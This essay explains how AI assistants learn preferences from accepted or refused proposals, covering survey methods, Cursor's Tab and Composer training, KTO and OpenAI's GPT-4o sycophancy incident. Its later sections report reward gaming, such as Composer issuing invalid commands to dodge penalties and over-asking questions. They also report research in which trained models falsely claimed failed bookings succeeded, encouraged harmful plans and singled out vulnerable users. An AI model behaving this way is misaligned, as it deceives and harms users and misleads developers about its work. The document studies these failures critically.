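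Hanemann and Kanninen suggest removing the surprise by telling the person at the start that the cost will lie between two amounts. The interviewer then asks about one of them, picked at random, and asks about the other only if the first answer doesn't already imply the answer to the second. A person who refuses the lower amount, for example, isn't asked about the higher one. This halves the number of follow-up questions on average, and in simulations the estimates were nearly as precise as when everyone was asked a follow-up.

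### Approving without reading

Users of AI agents can develop a similar habit for a different reason. An agent that writes code may ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon, nearly always for something harmless. Its user learns that "allow" is usually the right answer and that reading each request slows the work down.

An approval rate doesn't show how carefully people read. Suppose users approve 95% of an agent's requests. They may read every request and find 95% acceptable, or they may approve half without reading them and 90% of the rest, which also gives 95%. If the agent then asks to do something that every careful reader would refuse, users who read every request will stop it, but users who read only half will let it through half the time. Making fewer, more important requests might restore people's attention, although the agent would then do more without asking.

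To see how this habit affects the estimated weights, suppose that the traveller accepts 30% of proposals without reading them and otherwise follows the logistic rule with β = 2 and c = 0. The probability of acceptance is

P(accept) = 0.3 + 0.7 × σ(2 × gain)

For proposal A, which saves two hours and costs €10 more, the probabilities are 0.517, 0.812 and 0.960 for w = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. With full attention they were 0.310, 0.731 and 0.943. Starting from equal priors, Bayes' rule gives these posteriors:

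| Answer to A | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, ignoring the habit | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Yes, allowing for the habit | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| No, ignoring or allowing for it | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

After the acceptance, an assistant that ignores the habit multiplies the odds of w = 0.8 over w = 0.2 by 3, when it should multiply them by 1.9. A refusal changes the odds by the same factor whether or not the assistant accounts for the habit, because the person reads every proposal they refuse. The habit multiplies the probability of a refusal by 0.7 for each w, and the 0.7 cancels when the assistant divides by the total. Counting unread messages as refusals had the opposite effect, making refusals weaker evidence about w and leaving acceptances as informative as before.

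Over many answers, the direction of the error depends on what the assistant proposes. A traveller with w = 0.8, who values an hour at €40, now accepts A 96% of the time and B, which loses an hour and saves €20, 52% of the time. If the assistant ignores the habit and always offers A, it will estimate that an hour is worth €63. If it always offers B, it will estimate €19. If it offers both, no single w fits both acceptance rates, which is a sign that the response model is wrong.

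This conflict can go unnoticed if the assistant also estimates the threshold. With β fixed at 2, w = 0.76 and a threshold of c = −0.31 fit the answers to A and B perfectly, as if the traveller would accept a small loss just to have a change. A negative threshold is therefore a reason to suspect that the person accepted proposals without reading them.

The remedy is to estimate θ along with the other quantities, but this requires more varied proposals and more answers. With two goals, there are four unknowns (w, β, c and θ), so the assistant needs at least four suitably different proposals. Each answer is also less informative. For A, the information gain falls from 0.24 bits to 0.14 even if the assistant knows θ. For C, which saves an hour and costs €20 more, it falls from 0.24 to 0.10, because most attentive travellers refuse C, so a larger share of the acceptances come from travellers who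 didn't read the proposal.

### Refusing a good offer on purpose

A buyer who knows that refusals lower later prices may refuse a price they would gladly pay. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* studies a seller who makes repeated offers to one buyer, as can happen when an online advertising auction attracts a single bidder. The seller announces its pricing method, and the buyer then answers in whatever way brings the largest total benefit. The paper cites evidence that buyers of search advertising behave strategically and that this reduces the seller's revenue.

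Ordinary learning methods can fail here while appearing to succeed. If the buyer accepts only prices below €1, the seller's prices will fall to that level. Ordinary regret is small even if the item was worth €40 to the buyer, because €1 was about the best price given those answers. The paper therefore uses *strategic regret*, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer.

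Its simplest method starts at a high price, cuts it by a fixed percentage after each refusal and never raises it. Suppose an upgrade is worth v to the buyer, the current price is p, and each refusal multiplies the price by k. Refusing today costs the buyer v − p and saves p(1 − k) on every later purchase. Let F be the number of later purchases, counting each for less the further away it is. The buyer stops refusing once today's loss is at least as large as the later savings, which happens when

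p ≤ v / (1 + (1 − k)F)

If each successive offer matters 10% less to the buyer than the one before, then F = 9 over a long series. If it matters 1% less, F = 99. For an upgrade worth €40, the buyer starts to accept at these prices:

| Price cut after each refusal | F = 9 | F = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €21.05 | €3.67 |
| 1% | €36.70 | €20.10 |

If the upgrade saves one hour, a seller who cuts prices by 10% and assumes the impatient buyer answers truthfully will estimate w at 0.68 instead of 0.8. With the patient buyer, the estimate falls to 0.27. Smaller cuts make false refusals less rewarding, but they slow the process down. From a starting price of €100, the impatient buyer accepts after about 100 refusals with cuts of 1%, compared with 15 with cuts of 10%.

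Learning fails when the buyer is as patient as the seller. F is then the number of offers still to come, so the reward for lying grows with the length of the relationship. *Learning Prices* proves that without discounting, every pricing method has worst-case strategic regret proportional to the number of offers, so the average loss per offer does not shrink towards zero however long the seller continues.

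Better methods exist for a buyer who does discount the future. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* proves that a broad family of methods that only lower the price can't bring strategic regret below the order of √T over T offers. It then gives a method that deters false refusals and keeps regret within a factor of order log T of the best possible. *Repeated Contextual Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, by Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, extends the problem to goods described by several features and gives a method with regret of order T^(2/3).

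Another method in *Learning Prices* separates learning from selling. In each phase, the seller first tries every price for a set number of rounds, then keeps the most profitable price for the rest of the phase. A buyer has no reason to lie during the selling rounds, because those answers don't affect any later price. A buyer who lies during the learning rounds gives up good purchases, and gives up more of them when there are more learning rounds. Adding learning rounds therefore discourages lying, but the seller then spends more rounds at poor prices.

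A buyer has no strategic reason to refuse the last offer they will ever receive. If a company finds that customers at the end of a contract accept offers they used to refuse, strategic refusal is one possible explanation. The company could remove the reason to lie by setting each customer's prices from other people's answers alone, but then it couldn't learn what that particular customer values.

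### Preferences that a proposal brings up

In all these cases, the person has settled values and the answer misreports them. But a traveller who has never thought about luggage may realise they need a checked bag only when the assistant shows them a fare that includes one. *ACCORD* (2026), a test of AI agents in shopping and travel planning, calls this a *triggered preference*. Asking directly doesn't reveal such preferences, because the person doesn't have them yet.

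Each half of the test contains 100 scenarios with simulated users. Some preferences are firm but unstated, some are flexible, and some are impossible to satisfy, so that the agent has to negotiate a fallback. A simulated user states a triggered preference only after the agent mentions the specific feature, and deflects general questions. *ACCORD* tested five language models from 2024 and 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall. These are its scores with the standard prompt, where 1 means that its choices satisfied every preference of that kind:

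| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Firm but unstated | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible, with a fallback | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered by the agent | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The scores for flexible preferences are high partly because an agent gets some credit even when it fails to satisfy them. The shopping score for triggered preferences is based on only about 35 preferences. In travel, each set of options contains one that satisfies everything, so an agent can satisfy a triggered preference by luck if it finds that option for other reasons. Requiring the models to consider their uncertainty before each step did not consistently improve their performance.

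All the users were language models following a script, so the test measures how well agents bring up the right features but gives little evidence of how often real people form preferences this way. Hanemann suspects it is common. He argues that people usually learn their own preferences by making choices, and that someone who has faced a similar choice several times can predict their next one fairly well. He presents this as an amateur's view of psychology, but it fits the hunters who were less sure of themselves when the offer was hypothetical.

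A triggered preference can distort the weights of other goals. Suppose the traveller has w = 0.5 and the assistant offers C, mentioning for the first time that the train has a quiet coach. The quiet coach adds 0.6 to the traveller's gain, raising it from −0.5 to 0.1 and the probability of acceptance from 0.27 to 0.55. If the traveller accepts and the assistant records only hours and euros, it will give w = 0.8 a probability of 0.68, although the traveller's view of time and money hasn't changed.

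When a person's answers change suddenly after the assistant mentions something new, the designer should suspect that the assistant's model of the person is missing a goal. The assistant can add the new feature with its own weight and keep its earlier estimate of how the person values time relative to money, but it needs to ask more questions to learn the new weight. It also can't tell whether the person already had this wish or formed it because of the proposal. The difference matters more when developers train an agent to get its proposals accepted.

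### Values that move between questions

Values can also change gradually while the agent is still asking. *Learning to Price Against a Moving Target* (Paes Leme, Sivan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of traders who revise what they think a product is worth as they learn more about it. The paper assumes that the buyer answers honestly and that the value changes by at most ε from one offer to the next.

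The seller keeps a range that must contain the current value, and each offer at the midpoint halves it. Before the next offer, the seller widens the range at both ends by ε, the most the value can move between offers. A range of width a therefore becomes a/2 + 2ε wide, and the width settles at 4ε. For example, if the value of an hour can move by €0.50 between offers, the width settles at €2. No other method can do much better, because even a seller who knew the last value exactly couldn't tell whether it was about to rise or fall by €0.50. Extra answers can't remove this error.

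The loss in revenue is larger than the error in the estimate, because the seller earns nothing when the price is even slightly above the value. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that the average loss is of order √ε if the value moves in the worst possible way, and of order ε^(2/3) if it moves at random with no tendency up or down. A seller who doesn't know ε can do about as well as one who does by first assuming very slow change, then doubling the assumed rate whenever an answer contradicts it.

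A buyer whose value has risen keeps accepting, so to detect the rise the seller also charges the top of the range in occasional rounds chosen at random. A travel assistant can do the same by sometimes offering a train priced slightly above its current estimate of what the traveller will pay. If the traveller accepts several of these offers, the estimate is probably out of date. The drawback is that the traveller will see a few offers they would usually refuse.

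### Testing the answers

The assistant can repeat a proposal after the traveller has had time to forget the first answer. If a traveller with w = 0.5 follows the logistic rule with β = 2, two answers to A will match about 61% of the time. If the answers nearly always match, the traveller probably has a stable reason that the features leave out, such as a station they hate. If the answers drift in one direction, the traveller's values may be changing.

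A version of this test, run across many travellers, can show whether one question affects the answer to the next. If 70% accept a supplement of €10, and 60% of those then accept €20, then 42% should accept €20 when the assistant asks about it first, provided the earlier question has no effect. If 55% do, asking about €10 first has lowered acceptance of €20. The test requires the designer to assign the starting price at random. Hanemann and Kanninen report that survey answers failed tests of this kind in two studies, and that other researchers found similar failures.

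The easiest way to detect that a traveller accepts proposals without reading them is to offer one that is worse on every goal, such as a train that arrives an hour later and costs €10 more. Its gain is −1 for any w. An attentive traveller would accept it 12% of the time under the logistic rule, and probably less often in practice. A traveller who accepts 30% of proposals unread would accept it 38% of the time. About 15 such offers would usually be enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right explanation. But a traveller who reads the offers may stop trusting the assistant, and one who doesn't could get a bad booking. The assistant should therefore use this test rarely and never carry out the change.

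Response times are easier to collect because the traveller doesn't have to do anything extra. Suppose 90% of acceptances of unread proposals take less than a second, but only 10% of considered answers do. After a fast yes to A, the posterior probabilities are 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35, almost the same as before the question. After a slow yes they are 0.17, 0.37 and 0.47, nearly as informative as an answer from someone who reads everything. The designer would have to measure these percentages, perhaps using the proposals that are worse on every goal. Discarding all fast answers would be a mistake because people also answer quickly when a choice is easy, as in Xing's data on tilted bars.

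Travellers are paying attention when they reverse an earlier answer, so reversals are evidence of what they value. For a traveller with w = 0.2, A is €5 worse than the old booking, and 58% of this traveller's acceptances of A are unread. If they notice the new booking and cancel it, the assistant should treat the cancellation as a considered refusal, unless their plans have changed in the meantime. Keeping the booking is weaker evidence that they wanted it, because a cancellation fee of €6 would be enough to make them keep it.

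## Training a model to be accepted

A company with millions of users can skip estimating weights and instead train the model that writes the proposals to get more of them accepted. Acceptance then becomes the goal of training rather than evidence about the person. Training reinforces anything that raises the acceptance rate, including ways of presenting an offer that don't benefit the person.

Suppose the travel assistant can mention or omit the price of proposal A, which saves two hours and costs €10 more. A traveller who doesn't see the price judges A only by the time it saves. With β = 2 and c = 0 as before, the acceptance probabilities are as follows.

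| Traveller | True gain from A | Accepts if the price is shown | Accepts if it is omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.310 | 0.690 |
| w = 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| w = 0.8 | +1.4 | 0.943 | 0.961 |

Omitting the price raises the average acceptance rate from 66% to 84%, so acceptance training would favour omitting it. However, the average gain per offer falls from 0.52 to 0.50, because the traveller with w = 0.2 accepts a worse trip more than twice as often. Omitting the price also cuts the information gain from 0.24 to 0.07 bits, so an assistant whose purpose is to learn w would mention it.

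### Cursor's Tab model

Cursor makes a code editor in which a model called Tab suggests the programmer's next edit. To explain how the company trains it, Jain gives a simplified reward: +0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

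A model that maximises this reward makes a suggestion only when p is above 25%. For any other threshold t, the designer can set the rewards to 1 − t and −t. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

The training method is a *policy gradient*. The model chooses partly at random, and each update makes a choice more likely if it led to a positive reward and less likely if it led to a negative one. Each update is calculated from an average over the current model's choices, so records collected before the previous update are out of date. For example, if the old model made one kind of suggestion half the time and the new model makes it a tenth of the time, the old records give it five times too much weight. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects fresh answers before the next update. This release and collection takes one and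 a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both models had the same opportunities to make suggestions, the number accepted hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the improvement was that users had fewer suggestions to reject, which helps because wrong suggestions are distracting. But the figures don't measure whether programmers finished sooner, kept the code they accepted, or got closer to what they were trying to build.

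The simplified reward also doesn't depend on how much an accepted proposal is worth. Proposal B saves €20 but loses an hour, and the traveller with w = 0.8 accepts it 31% of the time. The average reward for offering B is therefore +0.06, even though accepting it leaves this traveller worse off.

### Predicting acceptance before showing a suggestion

A company can also leave the model unchanged and add a filter that hides suggestions people will probably reject. Jain mentions an outside analysis from 2022, which found that GitHub's coding assistant Copilot computed a score from 11 features and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor guesses that the score predicted acceptance.

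Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, work out where such a threshold should lie. Suppose a suggestion takes L seconds to appear and V seconds to check. If the programmer accepts it, they spend E seconds editing it, and otherwise they spend W seconds writing the code themselves. Showing the suggestion saves p(W − E) − V − L seconds on average, so it is worth showing only if

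p > (V + L) / (W − E)

If a programmer needs 3 seconds to check a suggestion, 5 to edit it and 20 to write the code themselves, and there is no delay, the threshold is 20%. If writing the code would take 65 seconds, the threshold falls to 5%. A fixed threshold will therefore hide some long suggestions that are worth showing and show some trivial ones that aren't. But Mozannar and colleagues could not estimate these times well. Their best prediction of checking time was little better than always guessing the median, so they relied on the probability of acceptance alone.

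Mozannar and colleagues tested the filter on two weeks of records from 535 programmers at Microsoft. It could have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and the programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. Programmers rejected 77.5% of all suggestions, so hiding suggestions at random would have been right that often. A stricter filter could have hidden 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. Mozannar and colleagues calculate that this would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, but they expect that figure is an overestimate, and it does seem too high. Of every 1,000 suggestions, the stricter filter would have hidden 529, including 46 (about a fifth) of the 225 that programmers accepted. That leaves 179 acceptances out of 471, or 38%.

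Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing at the time. In a smaller data set, 21 programmers labelled their own activity, for example whether they were checking a suggestion or thinking about something else. Adding these labels raised prediction accuracy from 62% to 84%. The usual records lack these labels and count continued typing as a rejection, so a good suggestion shown at a bad time can look like a bad one.

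Choosing which suggestion to show by its chance of acceptance can also favor short suggestions. If each line of a seven-line suggestion has an independent 90% chance of being right, the first line alone is right 90% of the time, but the whole suggestion is right only 48% of the time. Mozannar and colleagues took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each off at every possible point, and ranked the pieces with a model trained on acceptances. When the prompt already included some of the solution, the top-ranked piece was in the shortest fifth for more than 60 problems, and for at least 40 it was only the first word or symbol. When the prompt contained only a description of the problem, the model showed no bias toward short pieces. Copilot may also have shown programmers mostly short suggestions, which would bias the model toward short pieces too.

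A reward can account for the effort of reading a suggestion. In *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024) reward a suggestion for the typing it saves and subtract the estimated time to look at and read it. With their default figures, a five-letter completion is worth showing if the chance of acceptance is above 10%, and a one-letter completion if it is above 19%. But in simulations with an idealized user, they found no evidence that reinforcement learning increased typing speed compared with a fixed threshold. They also cite earlier research in which people often preferred having suggestions even when these slowed them down. A high acceptance rate, or even a satisfied user, is therefore weak evidence that suggestions save time.

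### Composer and the questions that avoided penalties

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands on a user's instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described two ways the model had earned higher rewards without doing better work.

The first involved invalid commands. Cursor originally left these cases out of the training data, so Composer could avoid a negative reward by issuing an invalid command on a task it was likely to fail. Composer began doing this, and Cursor corrected it by counting invalid commands as failures.

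In the second case, Composer began asking the user to clarify instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward came from its edits and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. For comparison, under Tab's simplified reward, an edit with a 20% chance of acceptance scores −0.05 on average, while a question that counts as no suggestion scores 0. Cursor wants Composer to ask when an instruction is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward stopped the model from asking too often, and without a correction the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward, but doesn't explain how.

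An assistant that infers weights has a reason to stop asking questions once the answers are no longer worth the interruption, but Composer scored better by asking whether or not the answers were useful. In Tab's simplified scheme, a penalty of 0.1 per question would make asking better than editing only when the chance of acceptance was below 15%. The designer would still have to choose the penalty, which amounts to specifying one of the user's goals by hand.

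Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use than in simulated tests, because people who are trying to get work done notice when a model isn't helping. Each trick then reveals a problem that developers can fix. This argument is convincing for broken commands and excessive questions, which users can see, but weaker for tricks that work by keeping the user from noticing.

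### Learning from single replies marked good or bad

Chatbot companies can collect a similar kind of answer when users give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Most earlier training methods, including the popular Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), needed pairs of replies to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only single replies marked good or bad. The method is named after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

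For each reply, let r be the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the starting model. If training has doubled the probability of a reply, r is 0.69. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the replies that the model might now give. The loss is then

value of a reply marked good = σ(β(r − z₀))

value of a reply marked bad = σ(β(z₀ − r))

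loss = average of (1 − value)

This looks like the response model for proposals, with r in place of the gain and z₀ in place of the threshold. But r measures how far training has changed the model, not what the reply is worth to anyone, and the designer chooses β. If a blunt change to the model raises r for good replies but also raises the average, the reference point z₀ rises too and the loss barely improves. Computing z₀ exactly would be slow, so the method estimates it by pairing prompts with replies that belong to other prompts.

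In the gradient step for goal weights, a surprising answer moves the estimate further. Under this loss, a very surprising answer has little effect, because the size of the step is proportional to v(1 − v), where v is the value of the reply, and so shrinks when v is close to 0 or 1. For a reply marked good with β(r − z₀) = −5, the step is about a 38th of its size at the reference point, whereas under the ordinary log-likelihood it would be about twice its size there. Ethayarajh and colleagues see the smaller step as protection against mislabelled replies, but they acknowledge that the model may also fail to learn from examples that are correct but hard.

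KTO matched or surpassed DPO in tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. The largest difference was on a set of school mathematics problems, where one model solved 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. For another model, KTO still did better than DPO with 90% of the good examples removed. Most of the labels came from splitting existing pairs of replies, with the preferred reply marked good and the other marked bad. The results are therefore better evidence about the loss than about how informative a real user's thumbs-up is.

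Later comparisons found smaller differences, and some favoured methods that use pairs:

- Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three small models with six methods. On a ten-point test of conversation, KTO left all three slightly below where they started, by 0.02 to 0.14 points. DPO equalled it on one model and did slightly better on the other two. KTO did make the difference between preferred and rejected replies easiest to detect inside the models, which evidently didn't improve what they wrote.
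- *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) drew the training data for both methods from the same set of programs, labelled by whether they passed tests. KTO and DPO came within 1.2 percentage points of each other on all seven scores.
- *Dual Caption Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a method based on pairs beat an image-generating version of KTO on all five measures, though this comparison comes from the developers of the rival method.

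The ranking may also depend on model size, as *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found for training methods in general. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves conclude that no single loss is best everywhere. KTO's practical advantage is that it can use the single judgements that products already collect.

### Flattery and deception from user approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment, and it isn't clear how much the ratings alone contributed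 to the problem.

The tests before the release relied partly on the same kind of approval. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went with the users and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

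In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how far this can go. They started with a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Simulated users rated its conversations, and the researchers used KTO to train the model on those ratings. They repeated this cycle several times.

In one of their four settings, which is close to the travel example, a user asks the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded, tried to talk the user out of the trip, or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong. In another setting, users sought support for harmful plans, such as returning to drugs,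 and the model learned to encourage those plans.

The model could also learn to treat users differently. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, it learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else. Even if it gave harmful advice to all of these users, the average rate over all conversations would be only 2%. In this case, the model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

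Two remedies helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples had little effect, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the data. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

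Language models played all the users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the settings were unrealistic. In one, users who followed harmful advice always had a good experience. The experiments therefore don't show how often real users would reward such behaviour, but the researchers argue that even a small minority would be enough for a model to learn it. They also expect other training methods to have the same effect, because they attribute it to the feedback and because a different method gave similar results in early tests.

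An assistant that infers the weights a traveller gives to time and money is also misled by its own lies. If it wrongly reports that a booking succeeded, the traveller's approval is no evidence of those weights. But such an assistant values a plan by its effect on the traveller's goals, and a nonexistent ticket doesn't save the traveller any time. It has no reason to lie unless its designer also rewards approval.

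### Influence that can help or harm

*Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers can't avoid this problem by ignoring an agent's influence on people, because any action can change a person's trust, comfort or expectations. It proposes that an agent should estimate these states and earn a reward for the person's satisfaction as well as for completing the task. For example, a robot might slow down and explain its movements to regain someone's trust.

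Such an agent can affect its own reward by changing the person. Tsoi and colleagues call the resulting problem *influential inseparability*: an agent that can improve a person's state of mind can use the same means to harm it. Anchoring on the travel assistant's first offer is an example. In the earlier calculation, a first price of €40 an hour led a traveller who values an hour at €10 to answer as if it were worth about €17. This would raise their chance of accepting a later offer of one hour for €15 from 38% to 54%, even though the hour is still worth only €10 to them. An assistant that can predict this effect could avoid the expensive first offer to protect the traveller, or use it to win acceptances.

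Tsoi and colleagues conclude that designers should model the influence openly so that they can restrict it, for instance by limiting how fast an agent may raise someone's trust. This seems right, since nobody can limit a quantity they don't measure. But trust is hard to measure, and rewarding an agent for satisfaction gives it an incentive to influence that trust. The proposal is a position paper, and its safeguards remain untested. In its one experiment, people rated a robot as more competent when its operator had been told to drive it more competently. This shows that a robot's behaviour affects people's opinions of it, but not that anyone can separate helpful influence from manipulation.

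### The case for training on acceptance

Companies use acceptance training partly because of its scale. Cursor's training cycle for Composer uses billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from real sessions and can produce a new version about every five hours. Each answer carries little information, but users give enough answers to train a large model, more than any survey or laboratory study could collect.

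Another advantage of training on acceptance is that nobody has to list the goals. An assistant that infers weights only for hours and euros will misjudge a traveller who hates changing trains. A model trained on acceptance can learn to avoid trips with changes without anyone defining the number of changes as a feature, provided that its input describes the changes. It also doesn't have to separate the weights from the threshold and the sharpness, because it only has to predict which proposals people accept. The drawback is that the model doesn't state its weights for the goals, so nobody can inspect or correct them. A model trained on many users also learns what similar people tend to accept, which may not suit an unusual user.

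Designers can also reward what happens after a user accepts a proposal. In a controlled comparison, Jackson and colleagues found that the new training increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. These improvements are small and reported by the company itself, but the measures are closer to what users want than an acceptance rate is, because an edit that stays in the code has usually held up to more scrutiny than a quick keypress involves.

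The same change would also help when the assistant omits the price. Suppose the assistant receives +0.75 if the traveller keeps the new booking, and −0.25 if they refuse it or cancel later. The traveller with w = 0.2 accepts A 69% of the time when the price is missing. If they cancel 80% of those bookings once the charge appears, the average reward falls from +0.44 to −0.11. Showing the price would give a higher average reward, about +0.06 if this traveller never cancels a booking whose price they saw.

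Rewarding the assistant for later outcomes is slower than rewarding it for acceptance, and those outcomes can mislead too. A traveller who finds out at the station that their ticket doesn't exist will penalise the assistant for lying, but one whom the assistant talked out of the trip will see no such evidence. And if a cancellation fee makes a traveller keep a trip they didn't want, the assistant is still rewarded.
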